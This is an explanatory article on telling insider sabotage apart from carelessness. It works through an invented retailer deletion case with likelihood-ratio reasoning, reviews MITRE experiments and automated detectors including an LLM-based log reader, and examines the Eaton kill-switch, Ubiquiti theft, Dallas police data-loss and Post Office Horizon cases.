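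The investigators also have to find out why the hour is missing. The central log server ran out of space at 17:00, and an engineer fixed it at 18:00. Other servers lost the same hour, and the administrator had no account on the log server, so she probably didn't cause the gap. If only her entries were missing, the investigators would have to find out who had removed them before relying on the rest of that log. They keep the gap as a row in the timeline, because otherwise a reader would assume the gateway log showed nobody else connecting.

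The database recorded the deletion at 17:51 UTC. Anyone who mistook this for London time would have placed the deletion inside the missing hour and before she unlocked her computer.

NIST tells analysts to take every plausible explanation seriously and try to prove or disprove each one. These are the main alternatives:

- An outsider with her password would have needed a way in. The remote-access log shows no connection by her account that day, and a search of a copy of her computer's disk finds no remote-control software.
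- A colleague could have used her computer, but would have needed both her password and her key. Her team's other cards had all left the building by 18:20.
- A scheduled job would normally have opened its own connection instead of using one that had been open for over an hour. The lists of scheduled jobs on her computer and the servers don't include the script.

The administrator therefore very probably ran the script herself. However, a colleague could have followed someone back in and borrowed her key, or malware could have deleted itself before anyone copied the disk. An interview may settle the matter quickly if she says she ran the script.

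The investigators can't tell whether anyone copied the customers' data before the deletion, because the database's audit log records connections and changes but not reads. Grier's method works on folders of files, so it doesn't help here. The appraisal has no bearing on what happened or who did it, but the investigators keep it in the timeline because they still have to ask whether she knew which database her window was connected to.

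## Evidence that separates carelessness from sabotage

Even if the administrator ran the script herself, the retailer's investigators still don't know whether she meant to destroy the live database. To find out, they need evidence that is more common in sabotage than in carelessness, which here includes both negligence and accidents. They can look for eight signs, but each also has an innocent explanation.

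### Eight signs of intent

Someone with no work reason to touch the data is an obvious suspect. Maloof and Stephens (2007) cite Leandro Aragoncillo, an intelligence analyst whom the FBI arrested after he allegedly printed or downloaded 101 classified documents about the Philippines, a subject outside his assignments. But records of people's duties are always incomplete. A manager may ask for something informally, or a company in a crisis may form a task force whose members search and print at odd hours. Maloof and Stephens's system, ELICIT, looks for people working outside their duties. Administrative staff in non-technical jobs were 10% of the users it monitored but caused 39% of its false alarms, apparently because their normal work spans the whole organization. The retailer's administrator did have a ticket for a deletion, though on a different database. Such a ticket is only partial evidence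 of innocence, because most people with tickets are doing their jobs but a saboteur might wait for one before acting.

The choice of target is most informative when a single mistake can't explain it. In the administrator's case, the test copy and the live database have the same name, so running the script in the wrong window would explain all of the damage. Investigators can check this by making the same mistake on purpose on two spare servers. If she had also deleted payment records on another server with a separate command, carelessness would require two unrelated mistakes in one evening. The number of deletions alone is weaker evidence, because one badly written script can delete dozens of databases in a minute. The Opexus brothers' deletions went on for several hours, which is much harder to explain as a mistake.

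Some of the saboteurs in CERT's files tested their malicious code beforehand, but careful administrators also test their scripts, so investigators need to know what a test was for. Trying a clean-up script on a spare copy to see whether it works is good practice, but trying it to see whether the security team notices is suspicious unless somebody asked for that test. The retailer's administrator doesn't seem to have tested her script at all. She saved it on Thursday, and the test copy, the obvious place to try it, was still full after the deletion on Friday. This fits someone in a hurry better than someone who had been planning the deletion since her appraisal.

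Damage to the backups can be one of the strongest signs of sabotage, because it usually takes a separate act whose main effect is to make the loss permanent. Nobody needs to delete the live system's backups to empty a test copy. But administrators do delete old backups to free disk space, and if a company keeps its backups on the same server as its data, one command can destroy both. The retailer's backup seems to have failed on its own, but the investigators should check whether the administrator read the failure warning on Friday morning, since a saboteur who knew the backup had failed might have chosen that evening because of it.

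Concealment is stronger evidence of sabotage when it comes before the damage. Someone who switches off logging on Thursday can't be covering up a mistake she makes on Friday, but if she clears the log afterwards, she could be a saboteur or a frightened employee who has just realised what she did. Negligent insiders have a particular reason to hide things, because they broke a rule. Concealment is also weaker evidence of sabotage in a company that dismisses people for honest mistakes, since more of its careless staff will try to hide their mistakes.

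Records can also go missing by accident. Maloof and Stephens lost two days of data collection for ELICIT to an administrative error and another five to an unexpected network change. A software fault also lost about 9% of the traffic until they corrected it. Later, when a test team simulated thefts by malicious insiders on the same network, the sensors missed two of them because someone had misconfigured a web proxy, which relays users' web traffic, so that the activity bypassed the sensors. An investigator who knew only that a thief's traffic was missing from the records might well have concluded that the thief had hidden it.

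A deletion soon after a grievance is stronger evidence of sabotage when the grievance is unusual. Companies dismiss very few people in any given hour, so a dismissal an hour before a deletion is striking. A poor appraisal a week before is much less so, especially if the company appraised everyone that week. Investigators should decide before they start how far back to look, since most people have a grievance somewhere in their past.

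Breaking a rule again after a warning is good evidence that the person knew the rule, which makes an accident less likely, but it is poor evidence that they wanted to do harm. If a nurse shares her login, gets a reprimand and shares it again the following week, the most likely reason is that logging in still takes too long. Deleting data a second time is more worrying when the person has already seen the damage from the first deletion, though they may have confused the same two identical-looking windows again. It also matters whether the warning reached the person, and a paragraph in a policy that staff click through once a year hardly counts as one.

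Finally, investigators can look at what the person did after the harm occurred. Few saboteurs would report the deletion within minutes and hand over the script, although one might offer to help to gain access to the evidence. The administrator's departure four minutes after the deletion is more ambiguous, because a saboteur might leave then, but so might someone who thought she had just emptied the test copy and finished for the week. Her manner in an interview is a poor guide, because people who already suspect her can interpret calm as coldness and distress as guilt. It is better to ask her for details that investigators can check, such as what she was doing on the live system at 17:42.

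### Weighing the retailer's timeline

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Suppose 30% of saboteurs and 10% of careless administrators had a poor appraisal in the week before the loss. The appraisal then has a ratio of 3. To update a probability, we convert it to odds and multiply:

odds of sabotage after the evidence = odds before × ratio for each sign.

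The ratios below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. In the Ponemon Institute's survey, malicious insiders caused 27% of incidents, which gives starting odds of malice of 27 to 73, or about 0.37. Multiplying by 3 for the appraisal gives about 1.1.

Now suppose the investigators believe that someone wiped the missing hour from the gateway log, and that 40% of saboteurs would do this but only 2% of careless people would. A saboteur is then 20 times as likely as a careless person to wipe the log, so the odds of sabotage rise to about 22 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

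But in the retailer's case, the log server had run out of space. A full disk or a routine deletion of old entries is equally likely to remove an hour of records whether the administrator is careless or a saboteur. The missing hour therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability of sabotage falls to about 53%.

| What the investigators know | Ratio for the missing hour | Probability of sabotage |
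|---|---|---|
| The survey figure alone | – | 27% |
| She also had a poor appraisal a week earlier | – | 53% |
| Someone also wiped the log | 20 | 96% |
| The hour is also missing, and nobody knows why | 6 | 87% |
| The hour is also missing because the disk was full | 1 | 53% |

In the row where the cause of the missing hour is unknown, the log server is assumed to have a 5% chance of losing any given hour by itself. A gap would then appear in about 43% of saboteurs' cases and about 7% of careless people's. A gap is therefore weaker evidence when a company's logging is unreliable, which is one more reason to find out what caused it.

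The 96% also depends on how rarely careless people wipe logs. If 10% of them panic and wipe them, the ratio falls from 20 to 4 and the probability to 82%. The starting figure is also uncertain, because the 73% of incidents that were not malicious include thefts of employees' credentials by outsiders, which the investigators have nearly ruled out. Without those thefts, the odds start at 27 to 53, and the appraisal raises the probability of sabotage to 60%. More seriously, the survey covers theft and fraud as well as deletions. If sabotage causes only 5% of database deletions, the probability is 14% after the appraisal and 76% even if someone also wiped the log.

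Investigators also have to count the evidence in the administrator's favour. Suppose careless administrators are five times as likely as saboteurs to have an open ticket for the same job on another copy of the database. The ticket has a ratio of one fifth, which lowers the probability of sabotage from 53% to 18%. This still doesn't settle whether she was negligent or had an accident. If she thought she was on the test copy, she had no reason to ask for the review that the company required on the live system.

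### Signs that share a cause

Investigators can multiply the ratios for every sign on the list only if the signs are independent within each group. That is, saboteurs with one sign must be no more likely than other saboteurs to have the next, and the same must be true among careless people.

Suppose 60 of 100 saboteurs and 20 of 100 careless administrators had a poor appraisal, and that all of them, and nobody else, complained about it to a colleague. Each sign is three times as common among the saboteurs, a likelihood ratio of 3. Because the same people show both signs, the two together still have a ratio of 3, which raises the probability of sabotage from 27% to 53%. Multiplying the ratios as if the signs were independent would give 9, and a probability of 77%. If the same people also started arriving late, this mistake would raise the probability to 91%, although the correct figure would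 still be 53%.

Real signs usually overlap only partly, so the right ratio for the appraisal and the complaint would probably be between 3 and 9. Investigators can group the signs that share a cause and count each group once, or ask how likely the complaint was given the appraisal. The same applies to technical records, so if a full disk on one server leaves gaps in five logs, the gaps count as one event.

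ELICIT ignores this problem by design. Each of its 76 detectors looks for one kind of activity, such as searching for sensitive terms or printing on a distant floor. A Bayesian network, a model of how some probabilities depend on others, combines their alerts into a threat score between 0 and 1. Three experts estimated how likely malicious and innocent people were to do each activity. Maloof and Stephens first designed more complicated networks, but getting all the necessary probabilities from the experts was too hard, so they settled on a simpler one that treats the activities as independent once we know whether the person is malicious.

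A crisis task force would violate that assumption, because its members would start searching, browsing and printing in unusual ways at the same time. One tester who played a thief set off 22 detectors on one day and 20 on another, and scored 0.999 both times. Although the tester was playing a thief, a score that close to certainty is probably too high. An inflated score does less harm to ELICIT's main purpose, which is to rank users so that analysts know whom to look at first.

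### MITRE's experiments

To replace the invented ratios with real ones, researchers would need to count how often each sign occurs among saboteurs and among careless people. They can create the groups they want to compare by running an experiment. MITRE, a non-profit organization that does research for the US government, has run several experiments with its own or other real employees.

For *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* (2009), Caputo, Stephens and colleagues gave monitored laptops to 61 MITRE employees. They said the study was a test of software that blocks keystroke logging, so that participants would consent to monitoring without knowing its real purpose. They randomly assigned each participant a malicious or benign role. In both roles, the participant had fallen on hard times and had to research a topic. In the malicious role, they had accepted a better-paid job that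 required them to bring inside information about a sensitive contract. In the benign role, they were doing research for a high-profile team at work and would earn a promotion if they performed exceptionally well. Everyone had 10 hours, spread over seven days, and handed in their findings on a CD. Neither the participants nor the person running the sessions knew the hypotheses.

In a study by Caputo and colleagues, malicious participants ran more searches and tended to keep whole documents, which the researchers call "grab and go". They delivered an average of 375 megabytes, compared with 69 for the benign participants, who were more likely to select and organize what they found. The malicious participants also split their work into more sessions and used indirect routes to information, such as search engines' stored copies of pages, apparently to avoid the monitoring.

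The random assignment is a strength, since CERT's case files have no comparison group. However, Caputo and colleagues report only the average amount each group delivered, so a few people who copied very large folders could account for much of the difference. The benign participants also had a reason to write something polished, whereas a thief can let his new employer sort through the files. Because the participants used separate laptops, the researchers couldn't see how a thief's activity mixes with his ordinary work.

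Two of MITRE's later studies are easy to confuse because each had 150 participants. According to MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024), participants in the 2018 study worked on-site and searched for and collected sensitive information, but did not send it out of the network. In the 2021 study, participants did the same task remotely and did send the information out. MITRE's undated *Malicious Insiders' Information Search and Collection Indicators from UAM* cites a "150 participant experiment" without saying which one. It probably describes the 2018 study, because its title mentions only search and collection, but the page also links to summaries of the 2021 experiment and later analyses.

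The "super malicious" group belongs to the 2021 study. MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes three groups with almost the same scenario:

| Group | Where they sent the information | Special skills |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | To a government customer, as part of their job | None required |
| Malicious | To a competitor | None required |
| Super malicious | To a competitor | Deep expertise in cyber attack and defence |

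In the study described in MITRE's *Identifying and Reverse Engineering Data-Driven Cyber Risk Indicators*, "super malicious" participants had more skill than the malicious ones, but their intentions were no worse. Fifty participants had specialist skills. The researchers recorded activity on the live corporate network during the week of the task and the weeks before and after, so they could see the thefts alongside ordinary work. They collected more than 10 terabytes of data and interviewed participants about their decisions.

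MITRE reports that anomaly detection, a very common method that flags departures from a baseline, was "not helpful" for detecting insider risk. Its summary gives no detection or false alarm rates. The interviews suggest this is because many of the methods participants used to hide or remove information broke no rules, and some were things colleagues did every day for legitimate reasons. Anomaly detection can therefore miss a thief who behaves normally and flag an honest person with an unusual task.

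Malicious participants searched for and collected information differently from benign ones, so some specific activities appear to be useful signs. Working outside normal hours was not one of them, and MITRE advises against using it as an indicator unless the pattern is extreme. The researchers also tested whether the order of activities matters. From 8,000 activities already identified as risk indicators, they generated 5,957,005 sequences, and only 13 looked potentially useful. With so many candidates, some of those 13 could easily be coincidences. MITRE recommends looking for combinations of risky activities in any order, though it adds that nobody yet knows how close together in time the activities need to be.

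Outsiders can't check much of this. MITRE's *Media & Publications* explains that the insider threat team keeps most of its research products unpublished to protect its sponsors and avoid helping adversaries. That is understandable, but it gives readers few numbers to support the conclusions. MITRE found that most of the useful indicators needed data from employees' computers, such as monitoring software collects, rather than from the network. Commercial interests may have influenced this finding, because DTEX stands to gain from it and its *Behavioral Science & Data-Driven Research* describes a partnership with MITRE that began in 2020. The finding could still be right, since a network sensor can't see someone copying text from one window to another.

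None of these experiments, as MITRE describes them, had a negligent group. They compared people stealing information with people moving it for legitimate reasons, and nobody had to destroy anything, so their results can't provide a ratio for the retailer's case. They could mislead an investigator, because an employee who copies an entire project folder to her home computer to meet a deadline would look like a "grab and go" thief. A better test for this purpose would add a group with a rule to follow, a slow approved way of working and too little time.

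MITRE (2026) includes negligence, mistakes and employees outwitted by adversaries in its work on insider risk. Its evidence-based guidance on setting thresholds for concerning activities, meant to reduce false positives, is listed as "Coming Soon!".

### Automated detectors

ELICIT had an unusually realistic test. Maloof and Stephens collected 284 days of traffic from a company's internal network and turned it into more than 91 million events, such as reading or printing a document. Members of the test team, working separately from the researchers, then acted out thefts based on real cases. Excluding two simulated thefts that the sensors missed, ELICIT flagged the thief on 16 of the 19 days of malicious activity. It missed both days of a software theft because its detectors concentrated on documents.

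On an average working day, ELICIT also flagged 23 of 1,548 other users, or 1.5%. If one thief is active that day, at most one alarm in 24 is correct. Maloof and Stephens argue that organizations protecting national security would accept this many false alarms, and that analysts could quickly clear innocent users by checking their history.

They assumed that all the activity except the simulated thefts was normal. If a real employee was breaking a security rule during those months, they counted him as innocent and any alarm about him as false. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database* could have the same problem, because it inserted malicious activity into the records of about 5,500 real users. Real data almost certainly include careless people, but someone has to identify them before a detector can be trained to recognise them.

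Most researchers don't have access to real data. *Anomaly Detection for Insider Threats* (2021) notes that most earlier studies relied on synthetic threat data, such as the dataset CERT released for testing detectors. CERT's dataset contains invented logs of logins, emails, file access, web browsing and device use. Release r4.2 covers 17 months of activity by 1,000 fictional employees, 70 of them malicious. *Anomaly Detection for Insider Threats* also warns that some studies were biased because researchers chose favourable measures or reused the dataset when they already knew the answers.

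Elbasheer and Akinfaderin (2025), in *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection*, trained a model only on harmless activity from r4.2, then flagged users whose behaviour it reproduced badly. They tried three methods of deciding which users to flag. In tests on separate releases of the dataset, the model caught every malicious user, but the share of its alarms that were right varied a lot:

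| Release | Benign users tested | Malicious users tested | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| r4.2 | 30 | 70 | 99% |
| r5.2 | 60 | 99 | 89–90% |
| r6.2 | 120 | 5 | 33–42% |

Even the r6.2 test overstates the model's performance, because it includes only 120 benign users, while the full release has 3,995 and the same 5 malicious ones. The best method wrongly flagged 7 of the 120. At that rate it would wrongly flag about 230 users in the full release, and only about 2% of its alarms would be right.

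Elbasheer and Akinfaderin describe unwitting insiders as "equally concerning", but their tests include only benign and malicious users. The model therefore had no chance to learn the difference between a saboteur and someone who makes a serious mistake.

RedChronos, a system that uses large language models to read logs, shows how a detector can pick up the peculiarities of invented data. Li, Zhu and colleagues developed it at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (*RedChronos*, 2025). A written prompt tells the model when to label a log entry malicious, and an automatic procedure repeatedly rewrites that prompt using examples the model got right and wrong. Li and colleagues tuned the prompt on 2,000 abnormal and 2,000 normal entries from r4.2.

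The first prompt had one rule for malicious entries, which applied if a web page's content was harmful to the company. After five generations the prompt had seven rules. One labels an entry malicious if it refers to an outside recruitment site, such as indeed.com or monster.com. Another covers words like "resume" and "salary" when the context suggests job-seeking, and a third covers several career-development words together, such as "growth" and "skills". A single match is enough to label an entry malicious. The system went from catching 88% of malicious entries to catching 98%, and its false alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 2.1%.

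The rule about job sites probably works because some of CERT's fictional thieves look for a new job before they steal. Real thieves often do too, but so do many honest employees, and looking for a job is neither malicious nor careless. For the retailer, a visit to indeed.com would be weak evidence of sabotage, as the poor appraisal was. Such visits may be slightly more common among saboteurs, but an unhappy administrator can also type in the wrong window by mistake.

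In its main test on r4.2, RedChronos caught 98.7% of malicious entries and wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless ones, which gives an alarm a likelihood ratio of about 45. That ratio doesn't help distinguish malice from carelessness, even though it is far higher than the appraisal's ratio of 3, because it compares malicious entries with harmless ones. Li and colleagues also used r4.2 for tuning, and although the system did about as well on r5.2, that is another set of CERT's synthetic logs. Changing the language model while keeping the same prompt on r4.2 raised the false alarm rate from 2.2% with DeepSeek-V3 to 64.4% with Llama-3.3-70B.

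Li and colleagues also report that RedChronos cut the number of logs that Xiaohongshu's security staff had to analyse by about 90%. This reduction is useful if the system discarded the right logs, but it isn't evidence that the system did so.

Newer systems may do better by considering what a person was supposed to be working on. In *Rising From the Ashes*, Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) say that detectors still produce far more false positives than analysts can review, and that a model trained on one company's users rarely works directly at another. They propose AI agents that would take into account a user's role, current task and organization, and explain why an event looks suspicious. In the retailer's case, such an agent could find the work ticket and notice that the two databases share a name. But they offer this only as a possibility and report no test of it. Their account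 of insider threats also covers only malicious insiders and outsiders using stolen accounts. If the administrator had knowingly skipped a compulsory review but never meant to lose any orders, neither "benign" nor "malicious" would describe her accurately, and a detector with only those two labels would still have to choose one.

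## Investigations that found sabotage, error or faulty records

The retailer's case is invented, so nobody can learn what its administrator intended, but four real investigations reached an official answer. A jury in Ohio found that a developer had sabotaged his employer. An engineer at Ubiquiti admitted a theft that he had blamed on a hacker. A law firm found no sign of malice behind the loss of police files in Dallas. In Britain, a public inquiry found that faulty accounting software had led the Post Office to accuse its branch managers of theft.

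### The kill switch at Eaton

On 9 September 2019 a company in Beachwood, Ohio, disabled the account of Davis Lu, a software developer who had worked there since 2007. The company's systems immediately locked out thousands of other users around the world. Federal prosecutors did not name the company, but The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), citing the local news site Cleveland.com, identifies it as Eaton, a power management firm.

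The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Convicted of Sabotaging his Employer's Computer Systems and Deleting Data* describes three kinds of malicious code. One kept starting new threads (tasks that a server runs at the same time) without ending the old ones, until servers crashed or hung. Another deleted coworkers' profile files. The third, a "kill switch", checked whether the account of Lu, the convicted employee, was still enabled in Active Directory, the company's list of users, and locked everybody out if it wasn't. Lu had introduced malicious code by 4 August, five weeks before the lockout.

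The department doesn't describe Lu's defence, but the crashes and the lockout would each fit an innocent explanation. Programmers often write endless loops by accident, and companies sometimes close a former employee's account and then discover that an important job was running under it.

The kill switch's code fits the second explanation very poorly. If a job had merely depended on Lu's account, closing the account would have stopped that job. There is no obvious work reason for a program to check whether one developer's account is active and lock out everyone else when it isn't. Lu named the kill switch "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". He also gave other programs names that mean "destruction" in Japanese and "sleep" or "lethargy" in Chinese, though programmers sometimes give harmless code odd names.

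Most of the other evidence would have been weak by itself. A 2018 reorganization had reduced Lu's responsibilities and access, but presumably other people's too. He had searched the internet for ways to gain higher permissions, hide processes and delete files quickly. Prosecutors took the searches as a sign that he meant to hinder colleagues trying to repair the damage, but a developer can have ordinary reasons to look up all three.

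According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, he deleted encrypted data from his laptop on the day the company told him to hand it in, then ran a command so that forensic software could not recover the data. Many people clear personal files off a work laptop before returning it, but few go that far. An employee frightened after an accident might, but he had written the code by 4 August, so fear on 9 September can't explain why he wrote it.

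In March 2025 the jury convicted Lu of intentionally damaging protected computers, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The department gives 9 September as the date of his termination but also says that he worked for the company until October. Tom's Hardware quotes the department as saying that the switch was triggered when the company placed him on leave, which would reconcile the two dates.

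The department's announcements also don't explain how investigators tied the code to Lu. The name alone wouldn't be enough, because a colleague could have used his initials to frame him. Boggs (2015), writing for a federal appeals court in *United States v. Ibrahimshah Shahulhameed*, described the link more explicitly in an older case. A few hours after a contractor for Toyota lost his job in 2012, an attack disabled several of the company's servers. Toyota traced it to his Toyota-owned laptop and user account, and an independent investigator and the FBI corroborated this. Their agreement adds some support, but less than three separate findings would if they all relied on the same logs.

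### The thief on the response team

Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer with credentials for his employer's accounts on AWS and GitHub, a service that stores code. In December 2020, while interviewing for another job, he used those credentials to download gigabytes of confidential data. Prosecutors call the employer "Company-1", but SecurityWeek identifies it as Ubiquiti, which makes wireless equipment.

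Sharp then joined the team that was repairing the damage, and sent the company an anonymous ransom note. He demanded 50 bitcoin, worth about $1.9 million, to return the data and reveal a supposed backdoor. When the company refused, he published some of the files. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* describes several steps that would have misled an investigator:

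| What Sharp did | What an investigator might have concluded |
|---|---|
| Changed how long the systems kept their logs | There was little to find |
| Renamed session files | His coworkers had made the connections |
| Wrote as an anonymous attacker | An outsider had broken in |
| Spoke to the press as a whistleblower | An outsider had gained full control of the AWS accounts |

He also used Surfshark, a commercial virtual private network (VPN) that passes a user's traffic through its own machines, so Ubiquiti's logs would have contained Surfshark's network address instead of Sharp's. According to TechSpot, Sharp was copying about 155 code repositories when his internet connection failed and briefly disabled the VPN. Ubiquiti then saw his home network address.

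Until then, an outside attacker with stolen credentials was a good explanation. Such an attacker would be very unlikely to connect from Sharp's house in the middle of the theft, unless they had also taken over a computer there. In March 2021 FBI agents searched the house and seized the laptop that Sharp had used to steal the data. ForkLog's *American citizen sentenced to six years in prison for cryptocurrency extortion* adds that he had paid for the VPN through PayPal. These pieces of evidence support one another because Sharp, who may have controlled Ubiquiti's log settings, couldn't edit PayPal's records from inside the company.

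Several days after the search, he told reporters that a hacker had taken over the company's AWS accounts and that the company was mishandling the breach. The stock fell about 20% after the articles appeared.

Sharp pleaded guilty to damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and lying to the FBI, and was sentenced to six years in prison in May 2023. Lee reports in *For Stealing Files From Ubiquiti Nickolas Sharp Got SDNY Plea Deal* that prosecutors dropped a separate extortion count. There was no trial, so no jury compared the competing accounts.

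Slashdot's *Ex-Ubiquiti Engineer Behind 'Breathtaking' Data Theft Gets 6-Year Prison Term*, which quotes Ars Technica, reports that Sharp offered a new explanation at his sentencing, calling the attack an "unsanctioned security drill" that had made the company safer. The judge rejected this explanation. A drill would explain the copying and the disguise, since a realistic test has to look like a real attack. It doesn't explain why he published files when the company wouldn't pay, or why he lied to the FBI when he could have told the agents about the drill.

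Ubiquiti might not have caught him without the outage. The PayPal payment could have identified him eventually, but investigators would first have needed a reason to ask whether an employee was using the Surfshark address. A similar thief whose internet connection never dropped might not appear in the public record.

Keeping someone like Sharp off a response team is hard, because the people best able to repair a cloud system usually hold its credentials. It helps if someone outside the team already has a copy of the logs.

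### The Dallas police files

In March 2021 a backup technician in the city of Dallas's IT department deleted millions of archived police files, many of them evidence gathered by the family violence unit. The most detailed account is *Report to the City of Dallas March 2021 Data Loss Incident* (2022) by Kirkland & Ellis, a law firm the city hired.

The city had been moving old files to cheaper cloud storage. Software from a company called Commvault replaced each archived file with a stub, a small placeholder that fetched the real file when someone opened it. As the cloud bills grew, the IT department decided to bring everything back to servers at City Hall. Commvault's procedure for this has three steps:

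1. Restore the archived files, so that each one replaces its stub.
2. Copy the restored files to the new servers.
3. Delete the archive.

The technician tried the first step in January, but the restoration was incomplete on some servers, and he copied stubs to City Hall without the files behind them. He then waited 30 days and took the lack of complaints as proof that the move had worked. This was a very poor test, because users could probably still open the files from the cloud through the stubs at City Hall until he deleted the archive, whether or not the files had moved.

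On 30 and 31 March he deleted what he believed was a redundant old copy. Police officers began reporting missing files on the morning of Monday 5 April.

The records could easily look like evidence of sabotage. Commvault's software warned him twice that his commands would delete data, and to delete some of the archive settings he had to type the words "erase and reuse media". He had already deleted a second copy of the archive, stored in Arizona. From May to August, after everyone in his department knew about the loss, he kept deleting things in Commvault.

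Each of these has a plausible innocent explanation. He told the investigators he ignored the warnings because he thought they referred only to the old copy. A technician who had moved every file correctly would have seen the same warnings and typed the same words, so neither helps to distinguish a saboteur from someone who was mistaken about what he had copied.

Deleting the Arizona copy was the first item on a written plan that the technician's managers had approved, because that copy accounted for much of the cost. The technician said Commvault's sales engineer had advised against deleting it and that his own supervisors had told him to go ahead. The engineer said he had not objected. The later deletions destroyed no data, because the data was backed up elsewhere or had never been in the archive. That fits the technician's statement that he didn't expect them to affect any data, although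 they still showed very bad judgment.

The evidence for a mistake is stronger. The technician had tried to restore the files before moving them. On 5 April he stopped the deletions at about 11:00, asked Commvault for help at 12:08, and told his supervisor at about 12:30 that he had made a "mistake". That evening a Commvault engineer concluded that the stubs were failing because the technician had deleted the archives they pointed to, which matched the technician's later account.

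Officials looked for intent several times:

- The police public integrity unit investigated possible tampering with government records from 26 April to 9 June, according to Government Technology's *Dallas Terminates Worker Who Deleted 22.5 TB of Police Data*, and decided that the technician's action wasn't criminal.
- The City of Dallas (2021) published its IT department's own analysis in September, which put the loss down to either "misunderstanding or disregard" of the procedures.
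- Kirkland & Ellis interviewed 28 people, including the technician, and examined files from his computer. The firm found no evidence of malicious intent or criminal purpose.

City leaders sometimes claimed more than these inquiries had established. According to the Dallas Morning News' *Millions of Dallas Police Files Lost over Poor Management* (2021), the police found no apparent criminal intent but could neither prove nor refute that the employee had erased the files on purpose. D Magazine reports that officials told a public hearing he had been "cleared". Broadnax, the city manager, stated flatly in his memo to the council, *Data Loss Affecting the Dallas Police Department*, that there was "no malice here".

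Kirkland & Ellis was more careful. It wrote that determining the technician's motives was not a core purpose of its work, and it left the final decision to law enforcement. In autumn 2021, the FBI was helping the police find out whether he had acted deliberately.

A finding of "no evidence" proves more when the search was more likely to find evidence if it existed. Suppose investigators would find signs of malice in 60% of real sabotage cases and almost never in cases of error. Finding none would then be 0.4 times as likely under sabotage as under error, and an initial 20% probability of sabotage would fall to about 9%. The technician's prompt report would lower it further.

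The technician was an unintentional insider whose conduct was partly accidental and partly negligent. He lost the files by accident, because he believed they were safe at City Hall. But he was negligent in never running a report to check the copies, since he knew that his commands could destroy archived data. He blamed a lack of time for not running it. Erin Nealy Cox, who led the law firm's investigation, told a council committee that he had sincerely believed he was doing nothing wrong but had been "reckless", according to Fox 4 News' *Dallas police data loss*. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so her description fits the missing checks better than the deletion itself.

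### Criticism of the technician and the city

When the city moved to dismiss the technician in August 2021, its chief financial officer told council members that an audit had found a "pattern of error". The newly discovered losses then stood at about 15 terabytes. About 2.4 terabytes of that turned out to be intact, but 13.2 terabytes, most of it police data from mobile phones, was gone because he had deleted a separate archive setting. Kirkland & Ellis date the setting's deletion to January 2021, while the City of Dallas dates it to 31 March.

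In a sabotage investigation, an employee's history of mistakes should count slightly in his favour because it makes another mistake more likely, though it counts against him in a disciplinary hearing.

His training also bears on how much blame he deserves. He took a five-day introductory course in Commvault in 2018. After a firewall change stopped backups from running in 2019, a senior manager said he should have more training. He got it in January 2021, the month he began moving the files, and two of the three courses repeated what he had learned in 2018.

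Other failures belonged to the city:

- The managers who reviewed the plan admitted that they didn't understand Commvault well and had relied on him.
- Nobody had to confirm a deletion.
- The city had never turned on "soft delete", a setting that keeps deleted data for up to a year.
- Commvault had told the IT department by 9 April that it couldn't recover the data, but the department sent the police instructions for having missing files "restored". Prosecutors didn't learn of the loss until the summer.

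The delay affected at least one case, in which a murder suspect was released on bond because prosecutors couldn't quickly confirm that the police still had all the evidence.

Managers also had an interest in how investigators described the deletion, because those who had approved the plan would have shared the blame if the technician had followed it. The two who had approved it told Kirkland & Ellis that his "clean-up" wasn't part of the plan, and the City of Dallas calls the clean-up "unauthorized". The plan did provide for deleting the old cloud servers 30 days after the move, though the technician may well have gone further than it allowed.

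The city later required two IT employees to oversee any movement of data and a 14-day wait before permanent deletion.

### Horizon's false shortfalls

Subpostmasters run local Post Office branches in Britain. They count as insiders here because they handle the Post Office's cash and use its computer system, Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu supplied. Horizon calculated how much money each branch should have. If the subpostmaster counted less, the branch had a shortfall.

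A shortfall is the difference between the cash counted in a branch and the cash Horizon calculated should be there, so a mistake in either figure can cause one. If Horizon recorded a £2,000 delivery of cash twice, its total would be £2,000 too high, and a branch that had lost nothing would seem to be missing £2,000. An investigator therefore has at least four explanations to consider: the subpostmaster took the money, somebody else in the branch took it, somebody made a mistake at the counter, or the software was wrong.

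The Post Office in effect ruled out the last of these. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, found that a number of Post Office employees "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the original version of Horizon could make such errors (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1*). The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction" that its data was accurate. *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation* (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025) describes hundreds of people whom the Post Office wrongly accused of theft and fraud because of Horizon's faults.

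City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and only 50 to 60 of them escaped conviction, a conviction rate of about 95%. The Southern Riverina News puts the number of convictions at about 1,000. On either count, the courts were a poor safeguard, because a court that accepts the prosecutor's figures isn't checking them independently.

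Even a rare software fault can cause more shortfalls than theft does. If 20 subpostmasters across 10,000 branches steal in a given year, and the software creates a false shortfall at 1% of the other branches, there will be about 120 shortfalls, and only 17% of them will be thefts. If the fault affects just one branch in 1,000, a third of the shortfalls will still be false. Anyone who assumes that the software never errs will treat every subpostmaster with a shortfall as a thief.

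Three shortfalls in a row at one branch could come from a persistent thief or from a fault that nobody has repaired.

Investigators could have tested the software explanation by comparing Horizon's figures with outside records, such as receipts for cash deliveries or customers' bank statements, and by asking whether other branches were reporting unexplained losses. Subpostmasters were the obvious people to ask, but the Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, accepted in the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters".

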